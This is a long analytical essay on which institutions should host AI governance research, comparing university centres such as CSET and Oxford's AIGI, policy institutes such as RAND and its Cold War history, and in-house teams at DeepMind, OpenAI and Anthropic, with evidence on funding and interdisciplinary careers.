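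CSET's annual report for 2025 (CSET, 2026) lists testimony to House and Senate committees on AI trade secrets and Chinese technology transfer. CSET also ran a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, where people who disagreed strongly about the prospect tried to identify what data would settle their differences. It planned more work in 2026 on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. By July 2026 Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, had become its permanent executive director after serving as interim head. In August CSET published *Outpaced* (2026), on why the US government takes so long to approve secure computer systems for the military.

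This is a substantial record for a centre that is seven years old. CSET said in an earlier announcement that its staff of just over 50 had produced more than 120 reports, and that former colleagues had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and Stanford. The effect of CSET's reports is harder to judge, because its claims about its influence come from a document addressed to its supporters, and citations in official reports show only that someone read the work.

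CSET calls itself a think tank, and in many ways it has been one from the beginning. It hires analysts, publishes its own reports and has offices near Congress. Georgetown adds its reputation, colleagues in security studies and law, and students whom CSET hires as research assistants, but it does not seem to add tenure. CSET's early security came instead from more than $100 million committed for 2019 to 2025, most of it from one donor. CSET shows that a university can accommodate a policy institute without forcing it to behave like a department. It is weaker evidence that people can build academic careers around this work, because CSET largely avoids offering them.

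Its choice of topics may also reflect its surroundings. AI governance is one of its seven research teams, and much of the others' work concerns China and the US military. Matheny intended the focus on security, so the school did not impose it, but a centre in a school of foreign service, a short walk from Congress, has good reason to keep it.

### Oxford's second attempt

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) belongs to the cross-faculty Oxford Martin School. According to its *About* page, it has two directors from different disciplines, Robert Trager in international relations and Michael Osborne in machine learning. Trager has published in the main political science journals and also holds posts at Oxford's school of government and at GovAI. Toby Ord, formerly of FHI, is a senior researcher.

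AIGI does its technical work with the Department of Engineering Science. In March 2025, eleven months after Oxford shut FHI, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about £4.25 million over four years to create a programme in technical AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, was willing to fund the same university again, in a different unit and with roughly a third of what it had given FHI in 2018.

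*Why TAIG*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how the doctoral programme gives each student two supervisors, one from engineering or computer science and one from governance, policy or law. Students apply through one of the two technical departments, which still decide whom to admit. Those who want more training can enter through an existing doctoral centre in autonomous systems and spend their first year on technical courses. Graduates will have an ordinary Oxford doctorate in engineering or computer science, so nobody has to create a new degree for this mixed field or persuade employers to recognise one. However, a political scientist without much mathematics cannot enter by this route.

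Seven students joined in autumn 2025, including Mauricio Baker, who had led RAND's study of how to verify international agreements. Ben Bucknall, who co-led the catalogue of open problems in technical AI governance, is a doctoral student there too. Both were already contributing to the field elsewhere and still chose to join a university.

The initiative's international work is just as prominent. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), it held a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 with Tsinghua University and others, where British, American and Chinese specialists discussed how to spot an AI emergency early and respond to it. It also held a meeting in New Delhi before India's AI summit and brought Chinese, European and American legal scholars to Oxford. Marta Ziosi, a staff member, helped draft the code of practice on how developers can comply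 with the EU's AI Act. Ben Harack, a doctoral student, led a long report on verification. A company could pay for such meetings, but Chinese officials and academics may find it easier to accept an invitation from a university than from a competitor of Chinese firms.

This record does not yet show that AIGI has escaped the troubles that ended FHI. AIGI is younger and has a smaller staff, and FHI also got on tolerably with Oxford in its early years. Encouragingly, the engineering department advertised in September 2026 for an extra administrator, paid for by AIGI. University of Oxford's *Programme Officer* (2026) describes the job as supporting the programme's students, events and grant proposals and dealing with university procedures. Funding such a post in the host department is an obvious and cheap remedy for the shortage that hampered FHI.

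### Stanford and California: centres that grew out of international relations

Some university centres on international security have added AI to their subjects. The political scientist John Lewis and the physicist Sidney Drell founded one of them, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), in 1983. Dafoe gave his early talk on governing AI there, and Perry was working there when he joined the meeting with Nunn and Lugar. For much of its history, CISAC has had one director from the social sciences and one from the natural sciences. It adopted something like AIGI's arrangement four decades earlier, for work on nuclear weapons, and has kept it through changes of staff and subject.

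CISAC is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute, an interdisciplinary institute for international studies. Many of its senior researchers hold professorships in a department or fellowships elsewhere at Stanford, while younger ones come as fellows for a year or two. Morgan (2026) reported in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* that Amy Zegart, an intelligence specialist affiliated with CISAC, argued in October 2026 that frontier AI models need independent testing. Her case rests on how knowledge of the technology has moved from governments to companies, and what that means for national defence. A security scholar is well placed to make this argument, but designing the tests requires different expertise, which a centre rooted in international relations has to find in another department or hire.

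The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation shows how such a centre can enter the subject cheaply. It has a postdoctoral fellow in technology and international security, Eunji Emily Kim, who works in Washington. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) argues that governments helped design the early internet but were absent when private firms built the leading AI models. She suggests that they learn from the regulation of genetically modified crops, where they set the conditions for using a technology without trying to develop it themselves. This historical and political argument needs little machine learning. A fellow can do good work of this kind, but one person does not make a research group, and the post does not lead automatically to another.

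### Who can appoint whom

The four centres differ most in how far they depend on departments. CSET appears to depend on them least. Its analysts and engineers have no teaching department to satisfy, and their job titles would make sense in a government agency or a company. This lets CSET build the team a project needs, but its researchers have no tenure to protect them if funding ends.

AIGI can also appoint researchers from any relevant discipline. An Oxford Martin School call for postdoctoral researchers invited applicants from political science, computer science, engineering, law or policy for the same posts. AIGI's recent recruits include a specialist in random graphs and another in quantum networks. AIGI needs a department's agreement to take doctoral students, and presumably to create a professorship. CISAC shares its senior people with the rest of Stanford, so it benefits from their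 tenure, but it cannot easily create a permanent post in a subject that no department wants.

Contracts at AIGI are short, except for the professors who lead it, who have permanent posts. In March 2026 the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* (2026) offered a two-year contract with a salary of £49,119 to £58,265, and the administrator's post is for three years. FHI's contracts were no longer than these. Moving the work to a better unit has therefore let Oxford hire a wider range of people, but it has not made their jobs more secure.

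Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, thinks that university centres in general are vulnerable to institutional politics. He cites FHI's closure as proof and would prefer an independent body with its own endowment. One closure cannot establish how often universities close such centres. CISAC has lasted more than 40 years, and Harvard's centre is older. But the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty as FHI, closed after seven years. The universities that have kept their security centres longest put them in schools or institutes of international and public affairs. That pattern fits the claim that the host unit matters, but it would also appear if research on nuclear weapons had attracted steadier funding than research on humanity's future.

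### Whether disciplines punish mixed research

The main objection to this view is that researchers in a different host unit still need grants, publications and eventually promotion, and the people who decide on these usually belong to one discipline. A young researcher at AIGI may have two excellent years and then find that a computer science department considers her work too political and a political science department considers it too technical.

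In *Interdisciplinary Research: Trend or Transition* (2004), the sociologist of science Diana Rhoten reported on her study of six interdisciplinary research centres in the United States, which used surveys, interviews, observation and maps of who worked with whom. She found that researchers were enthusiastic and funders encouraging, but that the way universities organised the work was a weakness. Universities tended to announce centres and bring people together without changing the structures around them, so many members continued their own projects under a shared name. This gives some support to the view that housing matters, because it attributes the problem to something a university can change. But the study covered only six centres, none of which worked on AI or security, and it is more than twenty years old.

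Much larger samples are available for grants. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (*Nature*, 2016), Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which funds basic research in every discipline. Applicants label each proposal with its fields, and the researchers used these labels to score how interdisciplinary it was, using a measure of biodiversity from ecology. A proposal scored higher if it divided its effort evenly between fields and if those fields were far apart. Physics and history, for example, would count as further apart than physics and engineering.

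The higher the score, the less likely the council was to fund the proposal. The effect remained after adjustment for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of university. The finding is directly relevant because a project that joined machine learning with international relations would have scored high. It does not prove that the reviewers were unfair, because the data contain no independent measure of quality. Proposals that span distant fields may be harder to write well, or may promise more than a team can deliver.

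A later study, *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Ye Sun and colleagues, 2021), analysed 44,419 grants awarded by Britain's research councils between 2006 and 2018. It matched researchers whose grants crossed disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers had less impact in the short run, but over time the researchers won more grants and more money. This is compatible with the Australian study, which included every failed application, because the British data cover only people who had won a grant and so omit anyone the system had already discouraged.

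Interdisciplinary researchers seem to be most at risk early in their careers. *Slow convergence* (Berkes et al., 2024) followed 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013, and measured how interdisciplinary each person's early papers were by the range of disciplines they cited. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than twenty years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Some of those who stopped may have left for good jobs in industry or government, which in AI governance would often count as a success. Still, a centre that hopes to produce senior academics should worry about a gap this large, which two-year contracts do nothing to close.

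Journals may object to some ways of mixing fields more than others. In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy (2025) looked at nearly 129,000 manuscripts submitted to science and engineering journals, including rejected ones. Papers that drew on literature from several fields were more likely to be accepted, while papers whose topic straddled fields were less likely to be. Each effect was about one percentage point for a typical difference between papers. On this evidence, a researcher could use political science to frame a question about AI auditing without hurting the paper's chances at a technical journal, provided that the journal's readers recognised the question as part of their field.

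### Rewards in the two parent fields

International relations has its own difficulty with policy work. A long-running project at the College of William & Mary surveys scholars in the field about their teaching, research and views on policy. Respondents have said that peer-reviewed articles and books from university presses count for much more in a career than reports for policymakers. *International Relations in the US Academy* (Maliniak et al., 2011) compared three of these surveys with articles published in twelve leading journals since 1980. Most scholars believed their research was useful to policymakers, but few of the articles gave explicit policy advice.

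A scholar who spends six months studying how inspectors might enter a data centre therefore takes a professional risk, unless she can turn the work into an article on a topic such as when states accept inspections. Trager has managed to publish on both diplomacy and AI regulation while writing for leading journals, but unlike a doctoral student, he already had an established reputation when he began leading AIGI. Schools of public policy and foreign service generally give more weight to policy work of this kind, which is one of the better reasons to put a centre there. The surveys measure what scholars think their employers reward, and actual tenure decisions may be more or less generous.

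Machine-learning venues have become more open to AI governance research. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a track for position papers in 2024, and Reuel, Soder and colleagues published a paper there that year arguing that governments need more technical staff. The catalogue of open problems in technical AI governance appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ran a workshop on the subject at ICML in 2025, and reported that it received 80 submissions and accepted 64 as posters. The head of the EU's AI Office spoke at the workshop.

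A workshop that accepts 80% of submissions helps build a community but does less for a CV. The main conference accepted a little over a quarter of its submissions that year, and hiring committees in computer science know the difference. The papers that do best in these venues also tend to be more technical, on evaluations, watermarks or secure hardware. A researcher who mainly explains why a government would refuse a particular kind of inspection will still find few readers there. AIGI's choice to train its doctoral students inside technical departments therefore makes sense, though it probably tilts the programme towards questions that engineers recognise as engineering.

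### What a proper comparison would need

None of these studies looked at AI governance. Biomedical careers differ from careers in a field where companies, governments and think tanks compete for the same few hundred people. Australia's council relied on public money and academic reviewers, whereas CSET and AIGI got most of their initial funding from a private foundation that wanted mixed research. The evidence on careers is more worrying for these centres than the evidence on grants, because a centre with such a donor can do without a grants panel's approval for years, but its junior staff will need to satisfy hiring committees sooner.

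The closest thing to a controlled comparison is at Oxford, between FHI, which was in the philosophy faculty, and AIGI, which is in the Martin School and engineering. They share a university and a largest donor, and their subjects overlap. But FHI had a different director and a far wider agenda, and it grew in years when few academics took advanced AI seriously. By the time Oxford's engineers agreed to host a programme, any department might have been willing to do so.

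Counting closures across many universities would not help much. If a quarter of centres in single departments closed within ten years, against a tenth of those in policy schools, an investigator would need about 100 centres of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and there are far fewer than 200 university centres for AI governance.

Smaller events are more common and would provide more evidence. For one or two dozen centres, including the closed ones, researchers could record how many weeks it took to fill each post, how often a department blocked a candidate, how long each grant took to become usable and how much of it the centre had spent by the end. They could also follow every junior researcher for ten years to see who got a permanent post, in which discipline, and who left the field. They should also ask machine-learning researchers, political scientists and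 officials to judge samples of each centre's work without knowing where it came from. The most informative cases would be centres that moved between units of the same university and kept their director, staff and funding, as FHI would have done had its attempted transfer to the physics faculty succeeded.

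## The view that established policy institutes should do it

If CSET already works much like a think tank, an alternative is to leave out the university and give the work to policy institutes that have advised governments for decades. The usual example is RAND, which began as an adviser to the US Air Force. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, now runs it.

Officials already know these institutes. RAND has staff with security clearances, long-standing government contracts and former colleagues in the offices that would use its findings, all of which a new group would need years to acquire. An institute can publish a report as soon as its own reviewers approve it. It can also put a chip engineer and a former weapons inspector on one project even if neither is qualified to teach a university course. Sella Nevo, who came from Google and was directing RAND's AI centre in July 2026, says in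 RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that few organisations both understand the technology in depth and have credibility with national security officials.

### Mixed teams in Santa Monica

Project RAND began in 1945 inside Douglas Aircraft, with $10 million of unspent war funds, and became an independent non-profit in 1948. At first it studied mostly engineering problems such as satellites and nuclear-powered aircraft. According to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, the mathematician John Williams persuaded General Curtis LeMay, who supervised the project, that it also needed social scientists. Williams invited economists, political scientists and anthropologists to a conference in New York in 1947 and recruited many of them. Within two years RAND had about 200 academics.

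RAND kept departments with familiar names, which made it easier for people to return to universities. But department heads controlled their own budgets and appointments, and they used this freedom to hire from other fields. The mathematicians hired an anthropologist, and the aeronautics department hired a doctor. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* describes managers urging mathematicians and physicists to learn what the engineers and economists were working on. Colleagues attacked one another's drafts at sessions they called murder boards, so a paper had to withstand criticism from several disciplines before RAND released it.

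RAND's funding, like its staff, was unusual. According to Prasad and Schneider, 56% of RAND's work in the 1950s was for the Air Force under contract and 7% was for other sponsors, which left more than a third for research that RAND chose itself.

### From bomber bases to the second strike

Albert Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases, finished in 1954, is the best-known product of this arrangement. The Strategic Air Command, which LeMay by then led, controlled America's long-range nuclear bombers and had 32 bases in Europe and Asia. Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic, worked with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an engineer, Robert Lutz.

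Bases near the Soviet Union looked like a bargain, because shorter flights need less fuel and fewer tanker aircraft. If the aim is to do the most damage for each dollar, the nearest bases win. But Soviet bombers could also reach them easily, and the team found that American radar would miss aircraft flying low. An attacker could therefore destroy many of the bombers on the ground. The force left to retaliate is

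R = N × (1 − d)

where N is the number of bombers and d the fraction the enemy destroys before they take off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 bombers at forward bases would lose 90% of their number in a surprise attack, while 500 bombers scattered across the United States would lose 40%. The larger force could retaliate with 100 aircraft and the smaller one with 300.

Planners now had to measure R, the surviving force, because that was what a Soviet leader deciding whether to attack would care about. A large N would not deter him if he could make d close to one. Strategists came to call the surviving force a second-strike capability. A powerful but exposed force is also dangerous to its owner, because in a crisis the enemy is tempted to destroy it and the owner is tempted to use it before that happens. By 1959 the finding about radar and fuel had become a general theory of when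 nuclear powers are likely to attack each other, which Wohlstetter set out that year in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*.

The team recommended keeping the bombers at dispersed bases in the United States. LeMay resisted because he expected to lose some of his control over them to the rest of the Air Force. Wohlstetter went over his head to the defence secretary and to General Nathan Twining, who accepted the recommendations. Wohlstetter also proposed that bombers on their way to a target should turn back unless they received confirmation of the order, to protect against a false alarm.

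Few institutes today could repeat RAND's partnership with the Air Force. In its history of the partnership, RAND says the Air Force gave RAND researchers wide access to information about operations, technology, intelligence and plans. The Air Force could also carry out RAND's advice itself, since it owned the aircraft. In AI, private companies hold much of the equivalent information, and a government that accepts an institute's advice may still have to persuade or compel those companies to follow it.

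### Where the rational models failed

RAND's first large attempt at the same kind of analysis failed. Its analysts compared 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the cheapest way to damage the Soviet Union. The calculation was sophisticated but maximised the wrong quantity, and war planners had little use for the result. *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says the project did help motivate dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that involve a sequence of decisions. Wohlstetter's team succeeded partly because it questioned what the Air Force should maximise.

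Vietnam was the worse failure. Wallsten, who admires early RAND, follows the historian Alex Abella in blaming an assumption that people behave rationally and predictably. Bombing was supposed to inflict losses until North Vietnam gave up, but its leaders accepted far greater losses than American planners expected. RAND had evidence that might have warned them. Mai Elliott, who worked on its interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, recounts in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010) that the first team found a committed and disciplined enemy. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, told officials that air power was breaking the enemy's morale, which they were keener to hear. Having social scientists on the staff did not prevent the failure, since the disagreement was among them.

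RAND's strategists also had great influence but were not accountable to voters. Much of their work was secret, and the public only learned how officials had misled it about Vietnam when Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Political scrutiny could be crude. After a 1958 RAND book examined how wars end in surrender, the Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid federal spending on studies of an American surrender. Prasad and Schneider write that few senators were interested in the book, but managers learned to consider how politicians might misuse a title.

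Some critics go much further. In *A Litany of Horrors*, a hostile review of Abella's book, Johnson repeats the charge that RAND's service to the Air Force helped to prolong the Cold War by 30 years. Nobody can test that charge, and nobody can test the favourable view of RAND's influence either, because, as Wallsten concedes, the concepts RAND is famous for might have emerged without it.

RAND's independence also created problems with its main client, the Air Force. Its analysts found the Navy's Polaris missiles better than Air Force bombers and criticised the planned B-70 bomber, and in 1959 the Air Force froze RAND's budget. Prasad and Schneider think these disputes were probably one reason for the freeze, along with cuts to the Air Force's own budget. RAND found other clients, but each had its own standards and paperwork, and the share of unrestricted research shrank. By 1972 nearly half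 of RAND's projects concerned social policy. Its applied mathematics dwindled from the 1970s and stopped in the 1990s.

The federal government remains RAND's largest source of income. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025, federal agencies supplied 92% of its revenue from American contracts and grants. A client that large can influence what an institute studies through its choice of what to commission, without censoring any report.

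### RAND's AI work since 2023

RAND had employed AI researchers for decades, but its present programme began with private money. In April 2023, nine months after Matheny became president, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for him to spend as he chose. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that he used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. In October the foundation gave another $10.5 million, which Matheny divided among those two projects, RAND's graduate school and a new centre on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. (Critics in Washington have attacked RAND over these gifts, a dispute that belongs with the wider question of the field's donors.)

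The main unit is now the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND created it on 1 October 2025 by merging a centre on technology and security with one on biological threats. CAST belongs to a division called Global and Emerging Risks, which also houses a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. In March 2026, RAND announced that Matan Chorev, a former State Department policy planner, would lead the division (*Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026).

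CAST's leaders have more mixed backgrounds. Nevo is an information security specialist who led a team at Google that used machine learning to forecast floods. RAND's *Staff* page now lists Steph Guerra as director, with separate heads for AI policy, AI security and biological risk. The centre also draws on researchers from the rest of RAND and students at RAND's graduate school.

RAND's most technical recent work concerns the theft of AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes data centers that could run a finished model securely even if a powerful state were trying to steal it. The design divides the system into isolated parts, connects them with devices that let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proof to check that critical components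 behave as specified. RAND says that builders could do this now with proven technology, and recommends it for national security and emergency response. Engineers can judge whether the one-way links work, but deciding which models deserve such expensive protection, and against whom, requires knowledge of what foreign intelligence services can do and want.

Other projects rely on data that the researchers collected themselves. RAND worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to survey more than 1,100 AI tools for biology and examine 57 of the most advanced. It put 13 in its highest category of concern, many of which anyone can download for free. CAST also runs Canary with METR, a non-profit evaluator, to test what AI models can do in biology. Nevo says the models can already use remotely operated laboratories to design and make some worrying products without human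 help.

In August 2026 RAND also published a comparison of 1,181 American and Chinese companies that develop AI. *兰德报告揭示中美AI竞争新维度* (刘, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, reports that 61% of the American firms sold only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese firms. The Chinese firms more often made robots or served factories, transport and energy. About a fifth of the firms in each country built general-purpose models. These figures matter to an official who judges the competition by chatbot rankings alone, but they give a start-up the same weight as Google.

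RAND still runs crisis games, as it did in the Cold War. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI. Such games can reveal that nobody knows which agency would act first. They are poor evidence about whether the disruption will happen, because the designers put it in the scenario.

This is a broader programme than most university centres could run, and several of its projects fully qualify as technical-political research. Its influence is harder to judge. Nevo credits his centre with a pivotal role in American policy and in the security of AI laboratories, but he was its director when he said so. Other people's use of the centre's work is better evidence. In 2024 Nevo and his colleagues published a scale of five security levels for model weights, the fifth of which is meant to withstand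 the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology, a smaller policy institute in California, then set up an "SL5 Task Force" to work out how to reach that level, as the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes.

### Smaller programmes

Most established institutes have nothing on this scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, began working on AI through a few well-connected people. The list of grants that Muehlhauser published in 2020 includes two for work by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and two for Paul Scharre, a former soldier and Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons. Another grant, for planning possible AI projects, was just $24,350, according to Open Philanthropy.

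CNAS has nevertheless published serious work that combines technical and political analysis. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, examined how security features built into AI chips could help enforce export controls and, later, international agreements. Before joining CNAS, Fist held senior machine learning jobs and worked for an AI hardware company. He has since moved to another think tank. When only a few people in a programme have that background, one resignation can end a line of research. RAND has had the same problem. Muehlhauser's list includes a 2020 grant for the engineer Andrew Lohn's work there, and Lohn soon left for CSET.

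### Short grants, quick answers and scarce engineers

Institutes have to keep raising money. RAND is rich by the standards of the field, with $355 million in long-term investments, but it drew only $15.3 million from them in the 2025 financial year, less than 3% of what it spent. Donors had promised it another $51.3 million, half due within a year and the rest within five. RAND's gifts for AI work have also come in instalments, whereas CSET began with $55 million. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money in April and October 2023 and in April and July 2024. It added $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. At some point after July 2024 it also gave $6 million for the unit that later became part of CAST, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*.

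A director who does not know next year's budget will hesitate to start a five-year project on verifying training runs. Dividing the subject into studies that each end in a report is safer, even if none of them covers the hardest engineering. RAND answers that donations let it study questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. That is a fair reply for CAST, where RAND says researchers choose much of the work and donors fund it. Gifts that the president may spend freely are also more useful than grants tied to a single report, but they still run out, and the donor decides whether to renew them.

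Clients also want recommendations soon. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics, and that it moves quickly to give them what they need. Speed helps an official who must draft a rule this month, but it becomes a problem when the official wants a number that nobody has measured, such as the size of training run that makes a model dangerous. A careful researcher would propose an experiment before recommending a threshold. Wallsten adds that communications staff often remove the caveats when they simplify technical work, and suggests hiring editors to make the original readable instead.

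Institutes can resist this. In a 2025 study of the American power grid, RAND estimated that its proposals would free between 92 and 297 gigawatts by 2030. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, which makes planning harder, but the team was probably being honest about how much it knew.

Pay may be the hardest obstacle to remove. The leading AI companies commonly advertise salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, not counting shares. RAND spent $379 million on staff in 2025 but does not report engineers' pay separately in its accounts, so the exact gap is unclear. But if each engineer cost $600,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, ten would use up Open Philanthropy's $6 million gift in a year. Institutes mostly compete by offering public service, influence and the freedom to publish, which attract some excellent people, especially early or late in their careers.

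The shortage becomes more serious when someone has to check the work. A reviewer of a report on secure data centres should be able to find a flaw in its cryptography and notice an implausible assumption about Chinese intelligence. RAND advertised for one *Senior Research Lead* to oversee a "large research and engineering portfolio" on securing advanced AI. If the in-house experts wrote the report, the institute must look outside for reviewers, and many of the best candidates work for companies with a stake in the answer. Partnerships such as the one with METR bring in specialists whom RAND does not have to employ. CAST is also developing AI systems to speed up its research, which could relieve the shortage of analysts but would give its few senior reviewers more to read.

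### Telling research from commentary

An institute can employ engineers and still publish mainly opinion, so its staff list is weak evidence. A better test is whether a report's conclusion would be affected by changing either a technical assumption or a political one. Wohlstetter's case against overseas bases would have been much weaker if American radar had reliably detected low-flying bombers, and also weaker if Soviet leaders had been sure to give weeks of warning before an attack. The working paper on verification by Baker and colleagues at RAND also passes, because its conclusions depend both on what sensors can detect and on what states would do to deceive them.

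Good research can fail this test. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former officials and found that most continued the careers they already had. The study produced new evidence about government and required no knowledge of how models work. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by four RAND researchers, rests mainly on what has restrained states in past crises. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* is openly a collection of commentary by the institute's scholars.

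A funder could apply the test to everything an institute published on AI in a year, using the same kind of blind judging that would help compare university centres. An outside engineer and an outside political scientist would record whether each item passed the test and whether it contained new data, an experiment or a derivation. They would also check whether an outsider could repeat the work, which is often difficult when the evidence is classified or could help someone build a weapon. Over several years the funder should look for corrections, engineers who had used the results, and findings that displeased a sponsor. RAND's reports on Polaris and the B-70 would have counted heavily in RAND's favour.

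## The view that the work belongs inside AI companies

AI companies, like the Air Force when RAND advised it, hold the relevant information and can act on the advice they receive. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic know what their unreleased models can do and how customers use the released ones, and they decide when a model is ready to release. Some governance researchers have therefore concluded that they can achieve the most as employees of these companies.

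Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, moved to DeepMind in 2021. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he said he had already been informally advising two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. But "to be most impactful, it helps to be inside the company", he added, because there he could better understand the decisions and advise many more of the people making them. He also believes that in a crisis much depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. He wanted to strengthen leaders he considers safety-conscious, competent and wise.

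Miles Brundage made a similar case for OpenAI even as he left it in October 2024, after six years of leading or advising on its policy research. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called a job there one of the most impactful that most people could hope for. Regulation leaves many decisions about advanced AI to company staff, so he thinks the care they take matters a great deal. Anthropic (2026) emphasises information instead. It had long argued that safety research requires close contact with the most advanced systems, and it now applies "the same logic" to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society.

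The argument about information is the strongest of these, because outsiders cannot study what a company has not shown them. Dafoe's argument about leaders is harder to assess, since he works for the people he praises. His academic research also gives some reason to doubt it. He argues that military and economic competition pushes groups to adopt a technology whether or not they want it. A chief executive under that pressure may have little freedom to follow good advice. Dafoe answers that individuals matter most at a few pivotal moments, but nobody can reliably identify those moments in advance.

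### Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind

Dafoe first led a group called Long-term Strategy and Governance, according to CSER's *Allan Dafoe*, a profile from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. By early 2025 he was running the Frontier Safety and Governance team. ("Frontier" here refers to the largest general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini.) The team had three parts:

- Frontier safety tested models for dangerous capabilities, forecast when new ones would arrive and worked out how to manage the risks.
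- Frontier governance advised on norms, policies, regulations and institutions, especially those that affect safety.
- Frontier planning tried to anticipate what more powerful AI would bring, and advised DeepMind, the rest of Google and the public.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the team was "quite small" but hiring. It worked closely with much of the rest of the company, including the technical safety, responsibility and policy teams. A governance researcher who doubts a test can therefore ask the engineers who trained the model, access that few university centres can offer.

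The team's most visible achievement is its part in the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on extreme risks from its models. The idea behind it appeared first as research. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers test models for abilities such as cyberattack and manipulation, and use the results when deciding whether to train or release them. Its authors included Dafoe and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind published a first set of such tests in March 2024 and the framework in May.

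The framework defines critical capability levels, thresholds above which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. One of the first was the ability to automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. Google tests its models at intervals, and when one approaches a threshold, the company is supposed to guard the model's weights more closely or restrict its use. Choosing a threshold is technical-political work because it depends on both what the model can do and what attackers would do with it.

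A think tank could have written a similar document, but only Google could adopt it. Google might have had a framework even without Dafoe's team. Anthropic and OpenAI had published comparable policies in 2023, and Google released its own four days before a summit in Seoul where it and 15 other companies promised governments that they would have one. The team probably had more influence on the framework's contents than on whether it existed.

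Google also judges its own compliance. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. A group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise, while Google maintained that the promise did not cover experimental releases. An employee who helps write a rule may have no power to enforce it.

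Dafoe is now senior director of frontier strategy and governance, although the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page still listed his earlier title in August 2026. His new title no longer includes "safety", which may mean that others now run the testing or merely that his job has grown. Oxford refused him a dual appointment in 2021 but has since made him a visiting fellow at its AI Governance Initiative.

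### Rules and research at OpenAI and Anthropic

Brundage credits his teams at OpenAI with starting the external red-teaming programme, in which outside specialists try to make a model misbehave before its release. The teams also led the work on the first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI reports a model's risks and test results. Both practices are now common among leading developers. His teams also published research on regulating frontier models, on AI agents and on computing power as a means of control. This would be a strong record at any institution, and much of the work could not have been done from outside the company.

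More recently, about three dozen OpenAI researchers worked with the company's policy team on a paper proposing an industrial policy for AI, according to The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*. Research scientist Adrian Ecoffet led the project. Few think tanks could assemble that many people who build the technology.

In March 2026, Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute by combining three existing research teams, which study the limits of what models can do, their effects on society and their effects on the economy. The institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says the staff includes machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists. Its founding hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist and former DeepMind research director who now works on AI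 and the rule of law. Professors on leave have more independence than most employees because they can return to tenured posts if the company disappoints them.

The institute has already produced research that an outsider could not have done. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The paper estimates that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a rise that large would matter to any government considering how fast AI will improve.

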